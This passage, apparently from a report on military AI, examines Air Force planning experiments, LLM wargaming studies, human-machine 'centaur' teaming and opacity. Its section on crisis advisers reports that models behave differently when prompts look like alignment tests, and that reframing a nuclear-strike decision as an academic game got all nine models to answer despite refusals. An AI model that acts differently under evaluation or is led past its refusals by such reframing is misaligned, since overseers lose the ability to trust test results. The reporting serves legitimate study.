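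An exact optimiser can prove that no better plan exists, but only within the model people have built for it. A language model can take account of a sentence such as "the bridge floods after heavy rain" even if no programmer made a field for floods, but it doesn't prove that its plan is the best, or even that the units can carry it out.

One remedy is to separate drafting from checking. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents turn a commander's intent into detailed actions in stages, while a separate module tests the plan. Compared with a language model that wrote the plan in one step, the system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut the average operational cost by 41.7 per cent. The single-step method was a weak baseline because its plans often contained infeasible actions, so these gains don't show how the system would compare with a good human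 staff.

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a small experiment at the US Army's staff college in mission analysis, which a staff does before developing courses of action. Fourteen students using the usual methods took about five hours, or about 70 person-hours, while two students using language-model agents took two hours, or four person-hours.

The software's mission statements were clearer than the students', but it could not draw the maps that a briefing needs. Its briefing scored 60 per cent for equivalence to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on graphics. The score treated the human briefing as 100 per cent, so it measured resemblance rather than quality. The software's briefing also lacked risk assessments. The article attributes this to gaps in the instructions that people had written for the agents, and an optimiser can leave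 out something important for much the same reason.

American forces are nonetheless preparing to use these tools in real headquarters. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a prototype planning system for the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would combine AI agents from Scale AI with Anduril's software and a Microsoft language model.

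The U.S. Army tried a newer version of COA-GPT at a large exercise in California in July 2026, where leaders could draw on a shared map to show the software what they wanted. The Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says the system could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no measurements from the exercise. That estimate presumably covers only the drafting of a plan, not the time officers need to read it and decide.

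### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most detailed public figures come from a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software developers worked beside air battle managers, the personnel who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. The teams built prototype tools within a couple of weeks and tested them in simulated combat in Las Vegas.

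DASH 1, in April 2025, addressed what to do about an object on the map. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), four companies and one military team built tools for American and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers first worked through a scenario without the tools, then faced similar scenarios with them. Average decision time fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

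Some of that improvement may come from practice, because everyone used the tools second. Studies usually control for this by having half the participants start with the tools. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain, though. If errors were "on par" in the sense that the error rate was the same, three times as many valid solutions came with about three times as many invalid ones.

DASH 2 followed in the summer of 2025. Seven teams took part, and the task was to choose the best weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this was about 400 times the human rate.

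Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem, many more than a commander could read. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations appear to have been valid, a rate at which 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid. According to the same release, changing a single algorithm would have raised the valid share to more than 90 per cent, though this is a projection made afterwards.

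Colonel Jonathan Zall, one of the programme's leaders, said DASH 2 had proved that human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical", and the official release described the software's accuracy as equal to that of people. Claude was more careful, saying that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He cited a plan that assigned an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. This is the same kind of mistake as in the pairing example.

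Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to include such factors. He also said that a human would have to confirm that plans were workable for the foreseeable future. If an officer needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, generating and checking them takes a little over ten minutes, and the software's speed advantage falls from about 400 times the human rate to about five times. That is still a large gain, but it depends on the officer noticing a subtle fault in one minute.

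### DASH 3 and its surprising human score

The task at DASH 3 in September 2025 was to produce complete plans that could combine aircraft, ships, satellites, jamming and cyber operations. Participants from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The best software tool reached 97 per cent in under a minute, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The organisers said they saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output).

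The human score of 48 per cent, against the software's 97, may help to reconcile the two accounts of DASH 2, since software could make many mistakes and still equal people who were making just as many. The score does not mean that half of all military plans are unworkable. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The weapons data were also unclassified approximations of the figures participants normally used.

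People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under the time pressure that the organisers deliberately imposed, while the software retained everything. This advantage could matter in war, where staff may well face unfamiliar problems. But an experienced team working with familiar weapons would probably have scored higher than 48 per cent.

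The best tool's developers had reformatted the spreadsheets and converted the written parts of the briefing into a form that the software could process. In a headquarters, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed, and it is unclear whether the figure of under a minute includes any of it. Ohlund added that no tool in the experiment was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

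### Chaining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial, MASH, that combined the functions from the first three experiments. One company's tool identified possible actions, another's matched weapons to those actions, and a third's built full plans. Air Force software passed data between the three tools. Space Force personnel took part alongside Air Force battle managers.

The published evidence from MASH is limited. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could complete five or six. His comparison covers only one team, which had also had a week of practice. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and that "initial trends" resembled the earlier results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

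Errors can also accumulate when tools are chained together. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. A later tool might catch an earlier mistake, or might base a detailed and convincing plan on it. The Air Force has published no error rate for the individual steps or for the whole chain.

Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026) describes another DASH, held in July 2026, whose scenarios included sudden changes to the rules of engagement. Software measured runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, so the Air Force has comparative data, but the article gives no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what commanders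 face, but they are harder to score.

### What the published figures leave out

None of these summaries gives the number of plans behind its percentages. If people in DASH 3 produced 25 plans and 12 were valid, the score would be 48 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 68 per cent. With 250 plans at the same score, the range would narrow to roughly 42 to 54 per cent. Several plans from the same few people would also be weaker evidence than the same number from different teams.

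The summaries also give the best tool's score in DASH 3 but not the average. The highest of several scores can overstate how good a tool is, because it may be partly due to luck. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce valid plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each. The best of the seven will score 90 per cent or more about four times in five. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but if a headquarters bought one of the other tools, that tool might score well below 97 per cent.

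The scoring rules are also missing. It is unclear who judged whether a plan was viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. A viable plan may still be a poor one if, for example, it destroys the launcher with the last long-range missile in the region when an ordinary bomb would have been enough.

Weather was the factor behind Claude's example in DASH 2, so it would have been useful to test in DASH 3. But the simulation could not fully include weather, and people added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Such an announcement tests whether a planner can respond to a closure, but not whether software can identify without prompting that cloud makes an infrared weapon useless. The score of 97 per cent therefore does not show that developers have fixed the earlier fault.

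The largest gap is the lack of a full score for people and software working together. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon, argues in a briefing that testers cannot judge a human-machine team by measuring the human and the machine separately. DASH 1 reported the team's decision time, but its published error comparison was for the machine alone. DASH 3 scored the validity of people's plans and software's plans separately. A team might score above the software's 97 per cent if people caught its last few mistakes, or below it if they replaced good plans with worse ones. These experiments therefore do not show whether a human reviewer adds value.

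Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. This suggests that people improved at least some of the plans, or thought they did. The Air Force could test whether the edits improved the plans by having the same judges score each one before and after a person edited it.

### Language models as advisers in a crisis

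The DASH tools dealt with narrow questions about weapons and routes. Researchers have also used wargames to test language models as advisers on much larger decisions, such as whether to escalate a war. A model's behaviour in a simulated nuclear crisis is weak evidence of how well it would choose a bomb to use against a truck, but staff with access to a general-purpose model can ask it both kinds of question.

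A 2024 study compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which ran its own simulated nuclear crises with newer models, reports that the models in the earlier study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. The finding about aggression may not hold for current models.

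*AI Arms and Influence* found that models from different companies behaved in distinct ways, much as their predecessors had in a tournament of nearly 32,000 decisions. In that tournament, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it was disastrous for them. A headquarters that changes its supplier may therefore get software that proposes more or less risky courses of action.

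The wording of a request can matter as much as the choice of model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) set up a game in which a nuclear-armed state could destroy a rival that could not retaliate. Several of the nine models refused to answer when researchers asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Refusals are therefore a weak safeguard if planners routinely describe real options as exercises.

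Testing has a related weakness, described in the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). If a model gives different judgements when a prompt looks like a safety test, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it would advise a real headquarters.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players represent two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They argue that researchers do not yet know why AI players escalate and should find out. The cause might be the models' training, the prompt or the rules of the game. Each would need a different remedy, and a rule that works in one game might fail in another.

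Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform military planning without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One concern is that a model may both choose an actor's move and decide the result. If a model proposes a night attack through a marsh and then, as umpire, writes that the attack surprised the enemy, the success is only the model's own account of its plan. A physics-based simulation or a human umpire would be a more independent check, though neither can predict with certainty what a real enemy would do.

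The Air Force plans to use the same tools in its wargames to explore courses of action for both sides. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, admitted in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He hopes that simulating the personalities of commanders and operators will help, but warns that adversaries may think differently. If the simulated enemy commander reasons like an American, a plan could win every simulated battle and still fail against a real opponent who ignores the bait or accepts losses that an American would not.

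## The centaur: when a human and a machine together beat either alone

The Air Force scored people and software separately in its planning experiments, so the published results cannot show whether a team of the two does better than either alone. Supporters of the centaur idea expect that it does, an advantage called complementarity. The idea is named after the creature of Greek myth with a human head and torso on a horse's body. In a centaur team, the human directs and the machine extends what the human can do.

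Complementarity is a demanding standard because the team must do better than both the human and the machine working alone. Suppose an analyst identifies 70 per cent of vehicles correctly, a program identifies 90 per cent, and the analyst working with the program identifies 80 per cent. The program has helped the analyst, but the headquarters would make fewer mistakes if it let the program work alone.

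### From a chess match in León to the Pentagon

The idea comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a new kind of match in which each player had a PC running chess software. Kasparov called it Advanced Chess and hoped it would produce the highest level of chess ever played, according to his essay quoted in the discussion thread *On the rapid proliferation of powerful chess software* (2010). A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Because both players had computers, the match could not show whether a human with a computer would beat a computer alone.

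In June 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament that allowed any kind of help. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it under the name ZackS. They used three ordinary computers and four commercial chess programs, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of the grandmasters who entered had ratings about 1,000 points higher than theirs. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, failed to reach the quarter-finals.

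Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a machine but a worse process (De Cremer and Kasparov, 2021). One tournament is limited evidence for that lesson. The losing finalist was a grandmaster who also had computers and a strong human partner, so the final showed which team used its computers better. Only the games against unaided machines such as Hydra help show whether a team beats a machine.

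The idea reached the Pentagon through Robert Work and Paul Scharre. Work ran the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, before he became deputy defence secretary in 2014. Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, directed a CNAS programme on future warfare. He had spent a lot of time with Work while Work was developing these ideas, according to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015). In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), Scharre urged armed forces to follow the example of advanced chess. Work made human-machine collaboration the core of his Third Offset Strategy, a plan to restore an American military lead that Russia and China were eroding.

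Work's account of the chess evidence was imprecise. According to Defense News' *Human-machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy* (2015), he said in London that September that a human and a machine together would beat either alone "in 70 percent of the time". He gave no source, and it is unclear what the figure refers to. In November he said that two amateurs had won $20,000 against supercomputers and grandmasters. The winners received half of that sum, which was the whole prize fund, and he did not mention that the grandmasters also had computers. In December, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he put the F-35 pilot's helmet in the same category as the winning chess team.

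Scharre made the boldest version of the claim in a November 2015 press note, *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*. He wrote that human-machine teams were the best in chess and that "they will be the best in combat as well".

### Scharre's argument and the gun that defends a base

Scharre gave the full argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). It has four premises:

1. Machines are fast, precise and reliable, but brittle. Outside the conditions their designers planned for, they fail, often badly.
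2. People are slower and less consistent, but they can adapt to a situation that nobody planned for.
3. People and machines therefore make different mistakes.
4. Designers can divide the work so that the team has the strengths of both.

His main example is an American system called C-RAM, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at a base. Its radars detect and track an incoming round. Friendly aircraft often fly near these bases, so the software marks off a zone around each aircraft where the gun may not fire. An operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the machine to aim and fire.

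Sparrow and Henschke point out in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) that the gun could do the whole job without supervision. American doctrine requires an operator so that the gun is less likely to shoot down friendly aircraft.

Scharre distinguishes three roles a person can play in an attack. An essential operator does a task the weapon needs done, such as steering it. A moral agent judges whether the attack is justified. A fail-safe stops the weapon if it malfunctions or the situation changes. In April 1999, over Serbia, the crew of an American F-15E filled all three roles. They were steering a missile by its camera towards a reported radar when, 12 seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. They steered the missile into an empty field. C-RAM no longer needs an essential operator, but it keeps a person as a fail-safe.

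Scharre calls this way of dividing the work optimal in principle. However, he does not say how many wrong shots operators have stopped, or how many rounds got through while they hesitated, so the gun illustrates his argument without testing it. He also accepts that the approach has limits, because a large salvo may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. For this reason, at least 30 countries have similar defences with a mode that fires unless a person intervenes.

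### Brittle machines and adaptable people

The best-known example supporting the first two premises dates from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. As Scharre says, an automatic system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it had been programmed to do.

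One famous success does not show how often people adapt well. Crews were in the loop when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and did not prevent it. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, planners worked outside their normal training, where, according to the argument, people should do best, and fewer than half of their plans were valid. Armies can be inflexible too. Work liked to point out that in 1940 France had more and better-armoured tanks than Germany but had not worked out how to use them for rapid manoeuvre.

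The premise that machines are brittle has held up less well. In 2015 Scharre wrote that machines would stay brittle unless there were major advances in methods such as neural networks, and those advances have since come. In the U.S. Army War College podcast *AI* (2023), he said that GPT-4's performance on a wide range of mental tasks had surprised him. Software that reads orders and drafts plans can now handle many situations its makers never specified. But a detection model trained mostly on desert images can still fail in snow, so brittleness has to be checked for each task.

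### Whether the mistakes differ

A human and a machine can both be good at a task and still gain little from working together. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) gives the example of software that looks for roadside bombs. The easiest bombs to teach a model to find are the poorly hidden ones, which soldiers can already find themselves.

For example, suppose a road has 100 bombs and a patrol can spot 70 of them. One model finds 80, but the patrol would have spotted 65 of those, so the patrol and the model together find 85. Another model finds only 25, but the patrol would have missed all of them, so together they find 95. A buyer who tested each model alone would choose the first, even though the second helps the patrol more. Ryseff recommends judging a model by what it adds to the team. Similarly, Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces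 should pay less attention to a model's reliability and more to how well it fits the people who use it.

People and machines are also likely to share mistakes when they rely on the same evidence. Petrov could correct the satellite warning because he knew how a real attack would probably look, which the satellites did not measure. If a gun operator sees only the picture from the gun's own radars, the operator and the gun's software may both mistake a false echo for a target.

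### What happened to the human chess players

Chess also provided the main evidence for the last premise, that a team can have the strengths of both, but that evidence did not last. In the second freestyle tournament, in 2006, the games were faster, and four of the eight finalists were programs playing without human help. The organisers then lengthened the games to give people more time to contribute.

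*Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, in June 2007. About half of the 112 entrants let their programs play automatically, and they took five of the ten places in the final. If a human partner had still added much, the other half should have taken clearly more than five. The comparison is rough because some entrants had far more powerful computers than others. No grandmaster qualified, and ZackS, the winning name from 2005, came 54th.

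Scharre's 2016 report acknowledged in a footnote that when players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected that time limit to rise as computers improved, until people added nothing however long they had. In the 2023 podcast he said that chess had reached that point: "The human just gets in the way." Kasparov came to a similar view. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*, quotes him as writing that machines will be better than humans at chess for the rest of history.

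According to Scharre, Kasparov now prefers what he calls a shepherd model, in which the human picks the right program for the job and looks after several of them instead of helping to choose each move. In a headquarters, a shepherd would decide which software to use for a task and when to switch it off. Suppose one detection model is right 95 per cent of the time in desert and 60 per cent in snow, while another is right 85 per cent of the time in both. An officer who sees snow falling and switches from the first model to the second raises accuracy by 25 percentage points without checking each detection. To make that choice, the officer needs someone to have already measured how each model performs in snow.

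### How far war differs from chess

Both chess players see the whole board, while a commander sees tracks, some of them wrong, and stretches of ground that nobody has searched. Supporters of the centaur can therefore reply that chess is a poor guide to war, but hidden information does not by itself keep people useful. Scharre notes that programs have reached human level, and sometimes surpassed it, in poker and the video game *StarCraft II*, which both hide information from the players.

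Deception matters more. A program can practise against millions of poker bluffs because a bluff is a move within fixed rules, but it cannot practise against a kind of decoy that the enemy has not yet invented. In 2015 Work made this point, saying that algorithms rely on old data while a thinking adversary keeps changing strategy. Officers also learn from old wars, but they can reason about a new trick from general knowledge of what the enemy wants, and newer software can do some of this too.

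The aims of a war also shift, unlike the aim of a chess game. A commander may want a bridge destroyed on Monday but need it intact on Thursday. Ryseff argues that an algorithm can work out how to reach an objective, while only people understand which objectives matter and why. This is a strong reason for people to set the goals but a weaker one for them to check every target, because once someone has told the software to spare the bridge, it can apply the rule itself.

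Feedback is also scarce in war, which makes it hard to know whether the human or the machine is better at a task. A chess program plays itself millions of times and learns at once who won, but after a strike, nobody may ever find out whether the burnt-out truck was a launcher. This slows learning for both machines and people. The freestyle players could keep testing their programs at home, whereas an officer may never learn whether vetoing a strike saved a farmer or let a missile crew escape.

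People will therefore probably remain useful in war for longer than they did in chess, especially when they know something that the software has no data on. But the footnote about fast games still applies, because an incoming mortar round allows less time than a quick chess move, and the gun that Scharre uses as his model has to work within that time.

### When a second look helps

A short calculation shows how good a human reviewer has to be. Suppose a machine labels possible targets and is right with probability a. A reviewer checks every label, catches a share c of the wrong ones, and wrongly overrules a share f of the correct ones. If every catch turns a wrong result into a right one, then

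team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The machine alone has accuracy a, so the reviewer helps only if

(1 − a)c > af

A team of a machine and a human reviewer beats the machine alone only if the reviewer removes more errors than they add. If the machine assigns 1,000 labels and is right 95 per cent of the time, 50 labels are wrong and 950 are correct. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors removes 20. If the same reviewer overrules more than 20 correct labels, or about 2.1 per cent of them, the team does worse than the machine alone.

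The table gives the limit for machines of different quality. In every row, the reviewer catches 40 per cent of errors. The last column is for the case where a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong veto.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 | Errors caught | Highest tolerable f, equal harm | Highest tolerable f, missed error ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% | 100% |
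| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% | 44% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% | 21% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% | 4% |

As the machine improves, the same reviewer goes from useful to harmful. A person who wrongly overrules 5 per cent of correct labels improves the results of a machine that is 80 per cent accurate but worsens those of one that is 95 per cent accurate. This is probably much of the reason that human-machine teams lost their advantage over machines alone in chess.

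Dividing both sides of the inequality by (1 − a)f gives another way to put it:

c/f > a/(1 − a)

The right side is the odds that the machine is correct, which are 19 to 1 at 95 per cent accuracy. The left side, a likelihood ratio like those in sensor fusion, is the rate at which the reviewer objects to wrong labels divided by the rate at which they object to correct ones. A reviewer with a ratio of 19 only breaks even.

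The harm each mistake does can matter as much as accuracy. If a missed error means bombing a family and a wrong veto means losing one chance at a truck, treating the missed error as ten times as harmful may be far too low. Even at ten to one, a reviewer of the 95 per cent machine can wrongly veto up to 21 per cent of correct targets and still do more good than harm. The 100 per cent in the top row means that rejecting everything the 80 per cent machine proposes would do less harm than accepting everything.

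For a base-defence gun, firing on a friendly aircraft and letting a mortar round through are both serious mistakes. Suppose the software would fire on a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 engagements, the operator would prevent half of those shots, and losing an aircraft is 100 times as bad as letting one mortar round through. The operator then helps only if they wrongly hold fire in fewer than about one in 200 engagements. An alert crew might manage that, but nobody can tell without records of how often crews wrongly hold fire.

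The inequality assumes that catching an error also corrects it. This is true when the choice is whether to strike, since a veto prevents the mistake. It is less true of planning, where an officer may reject a bad plan and replace it with another bad one. If only half of the catches lead to a correct result, the tolerable rate of wrong vetoes also halves.

A human operator can also stop a system from repeating an error. This may be the best argument for a human fail-safe, and averages leave it out. Scharre compares the operator to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Suppose a software fault makes a system propose the same kind of wrong target 20 times in a row. A reviewer who has a 40 per cent chance of noticing each error, and shuts the system down after noticing one, lets through 1.5 wrong strikes on average, compared with 20 if nobody is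 watching. In 2003 the Patriot crews did not prevent the first mistakes, but Scharre credits them with preventing many more deaths by halting their systems afterwards. An operator can't provide this protection if whatever hides the first error also hides the rest.

A headquarters can also choose which labels to send for review. Suppose the 95 per cent machine marks 100 of its 1,000 labels as doubtful, and 30 of those are wrong. The reviewer again catches 40 per cent of errors and wrongly overrules 5 per cent of correct labels. Checking all 1,000 labels removes 20 errors and adds about 48. Checking only the doubtful ones removes 12 and adds three or four, so review now reduces the total number of errors. This works only if errors are concentrated among the labels marked doubtful. The machine may mislabel a well-made decoy with high confidence.

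### What the experiments have found

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published the largest test of complementarity up to that time, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. From these they drew 370 comparisons between a team and whichever of its two members did better alone.

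On average the teams did worse, though by convention the effect was small. Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores, was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). But the teams did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. The typical result was therefore like that of the analyst at the start of this section, who improved with the program's help but did not match the program's own performance.

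The average combines gains and losses. Teams gained 0.46 over people alone where the people were better than the AI at the task, but lost 0.54 compared with the AI where the AI was better. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent, which is true complementarity. The review inequality helps to explain the pattern, since the better reviewer was checking the weaker machine.

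The kind of task also mattered. Teams lost 0.27 on tasks that required choosing between options, such as a diagnosis, and gained 0.19 on tasks that required creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain is uncertain, because only about a tenth of the comparisons came from creation tasks and the confidence interval included zero. A military staff does both kinds of work, since drafting a plan is closer to creation and approving a target is a choice. If the pattern carries over, people will add more when they develop plans with the software than when they accept or reject its targets.

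The experiments were all published before mid-2023, so they used far weaker systems than today's. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and on tasks of that kind the teams did worse than the AI alone. Better systems may also be easier to work with, but the older studies cannot show how much that helps.

Two medical studies from 2025 suggest that a human-machine team's performance depends a lot on how the team combines its answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, by Zöller, Berger and colleagues, merged more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors had made on 2,133 written cases with the answers of five language models. The mixed groups did better than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. The study traced the gain to doctors and models making different kinds of mistakes, which supports Scharre's third premise,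 at least in medicine.

However, the doctors in that study never saw the models' answers. A formula combined their diagnoses with the models', much as fusion software combines independent reports.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what to do. The language models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on their own. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used a search engine or any other source they liked. Users often left out details that the models needed, and they did not always accept a correct suggestion. The study shows that a human-machine team can do far worse than the machine alone, but the participants were not trained staff and the models are now old,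 so the size of the gap may not carry over to a headquarters.

The contrast suggests a trial that armed forces could easily run. An analyst could record a judgement before seeing the machine's label, and software could then combine the two or flag cases where they differ. This takes longer than approving a label on a screen, but it keeps the analyst's judgement independent, since an analyst who sees the label first may simply repeat it. The Air Force could score both this kind of team and the usual kind in its planning experiments.

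### Better results, or a human decision whatever the results

Advocates of the centaur often conflate the claim that a human improves the results with the claim that a human must make certain decisions even if a machine would make them better. These claims need different evidence.

Experiments can refute the claim that a human and a machine together get better results than either alone, and in chess they have. Whether it holds for military work will vary from task to task and change as software improves. Robert Work seems to have had this claim in mind when he said that American forces should aim for teams that beat both humans and machines. Anyone who keeps a person in the loop only because the team performs better should be willing to remove the person when measurements show that the machine does better alone.

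The claim about who must decide concerns the human's role as what Scharre calls the moral agent. In 2023 he asked whether people should keep some tasks for themselves even if machines could do them. There is no agreed answer, for example, to whether an attack on a radar justifies the danger to people in a church next to it. Without one to score a machine against, the accuracy a in the inequality has no clear value. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who appeared with Scharre on the podcast, is firm that nobody should start a war on a machine's decision.

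Requiring a human decision can increase errors, and the inequality can be used to estimate by how much. If a machine is 95 per cent accurate, and a reviewer catches 40 per cent of its errors but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct labels, the team makes about 28 more mistakes per 1,000 labels than the machine would alone. Some of those mistakes could be fatal. A government may still think the requirement justified, but it should know roughly how many extra mistakes to expect.

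Requiring a human decision also demands more of the human. An operator who approves everything gets the same results as the machine alone. This neither improves nor worsens the results, but it fails the requirement that a person decide, because nobody has weighed anything. The operator may still feel responsible for what happens. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, argues that people who deploy autonomous weapons may feel morally responsible for what the weapons do, much as commanders do for their troops. His argument draws on philosophy and on research into how soldiers bond with robots, and he presents it as a theory that still needs testing.

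Competition makes both claims harder to defend. In May 2016 Work asked how the United States should respond if rivals let machines decide and those machines proved faster, "even if they're bad" (quoted in Scharre, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, 2018). In Ryseff's view, if human-machine teams do worse than machines alone, the Pentagon must either give up human oversight or accept a disadvantage against enemies with fewer scruples.

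Three teachers at the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, propose a compromise. They expect machines to lead in fast tactical fighting, where they accept that the centaur fails, but they want people to stay in charge of strategy. Strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and many of them concern what a war is for. But a single strike on the wrong building can have strategic effects, so a government that hands over the fast decisions may also hand over some important ones.

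## Opacity: what a commander cannot see in the machine's reasoning

A government can insist that a commander make the decision, but the commander still needs grounds for it. A system is opaque when its user cannot learn why it produced a given output. If the software labels the truck under the trees a launcher and nobody at the headquarters can find out why, the commander must accept the label, reject it or look for other evidence without knowing whether the software reacted to the cylinder on the truck or to a shadow beside it.

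Autonomous weapons are not necessarily opaque. An anti-radar missile homes in on known kinds of radio signal, and a close-in defence gun assesses threats mainly by speed and heading. Wood (2024) points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that most such weapons contain little or no AI. Opacity is a bigger problem for software that recognises objects, ranks targets or writes plans.

### Where opacity comes from

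The best-known cause of opacity is complexity. A neural network that recognises vehicles might contain 50 million learned numbers. An engineer reading one a second would need about 19 months to get through them, and would not find a rule such as "long truck with a cylinder". Wood distinguishes systems with too many interacting parts for anyone to follow in practice from systems whose learned reasoning people may be unable to follow even in principle. Better records help only a little with either. If the system saves the picture and the exact version of the network, engineers can reproduce a mistake and experiment on it, but they may still be unable to tell the commander why it happened.

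Secrecy can make even a simple system opaque. If a company sells an army a detection model but will not disclose the training pictures, an officer using the model in snow cannot find out whether it was trained on pictures of trucks in snow, although somebody at the company knows. Governments keep secrets too. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that Israel has disclosed little about how its target-generation systems in Gaza work. An army can often solve the commercial problem by writing access to the training records into the contract. Classified sources are a harder problem, because an army that explains that a label came from an intercepted phone call might lose the intercept.

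A long chain of inputs can hide weak evidence at its start. Suppose an analyst looks at a picture and marks a building as a barracks, one system copies the entry into a list of military sites, and another ranks the sites for attack. The officer reading the ranking sees neither the original picture nor its date, and may mistake one old report for three that agree.

*Measure what the machine does, not what it means* reports that a preliminary US military investigation concluded that a strike on a school had relied on outdated intelligence, which did not reflect the school's long-standing civilian status. Publicly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. The head of US Central Command has confirmed that AI tools processed intelligence during the campaign, but that does not establish that they processed intelligence about this building. Better records could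 remove much of this kind of opacity. If every entry kept its source and date, software could flag buildings that nobody had checked for years, though a person would still have to check them again.

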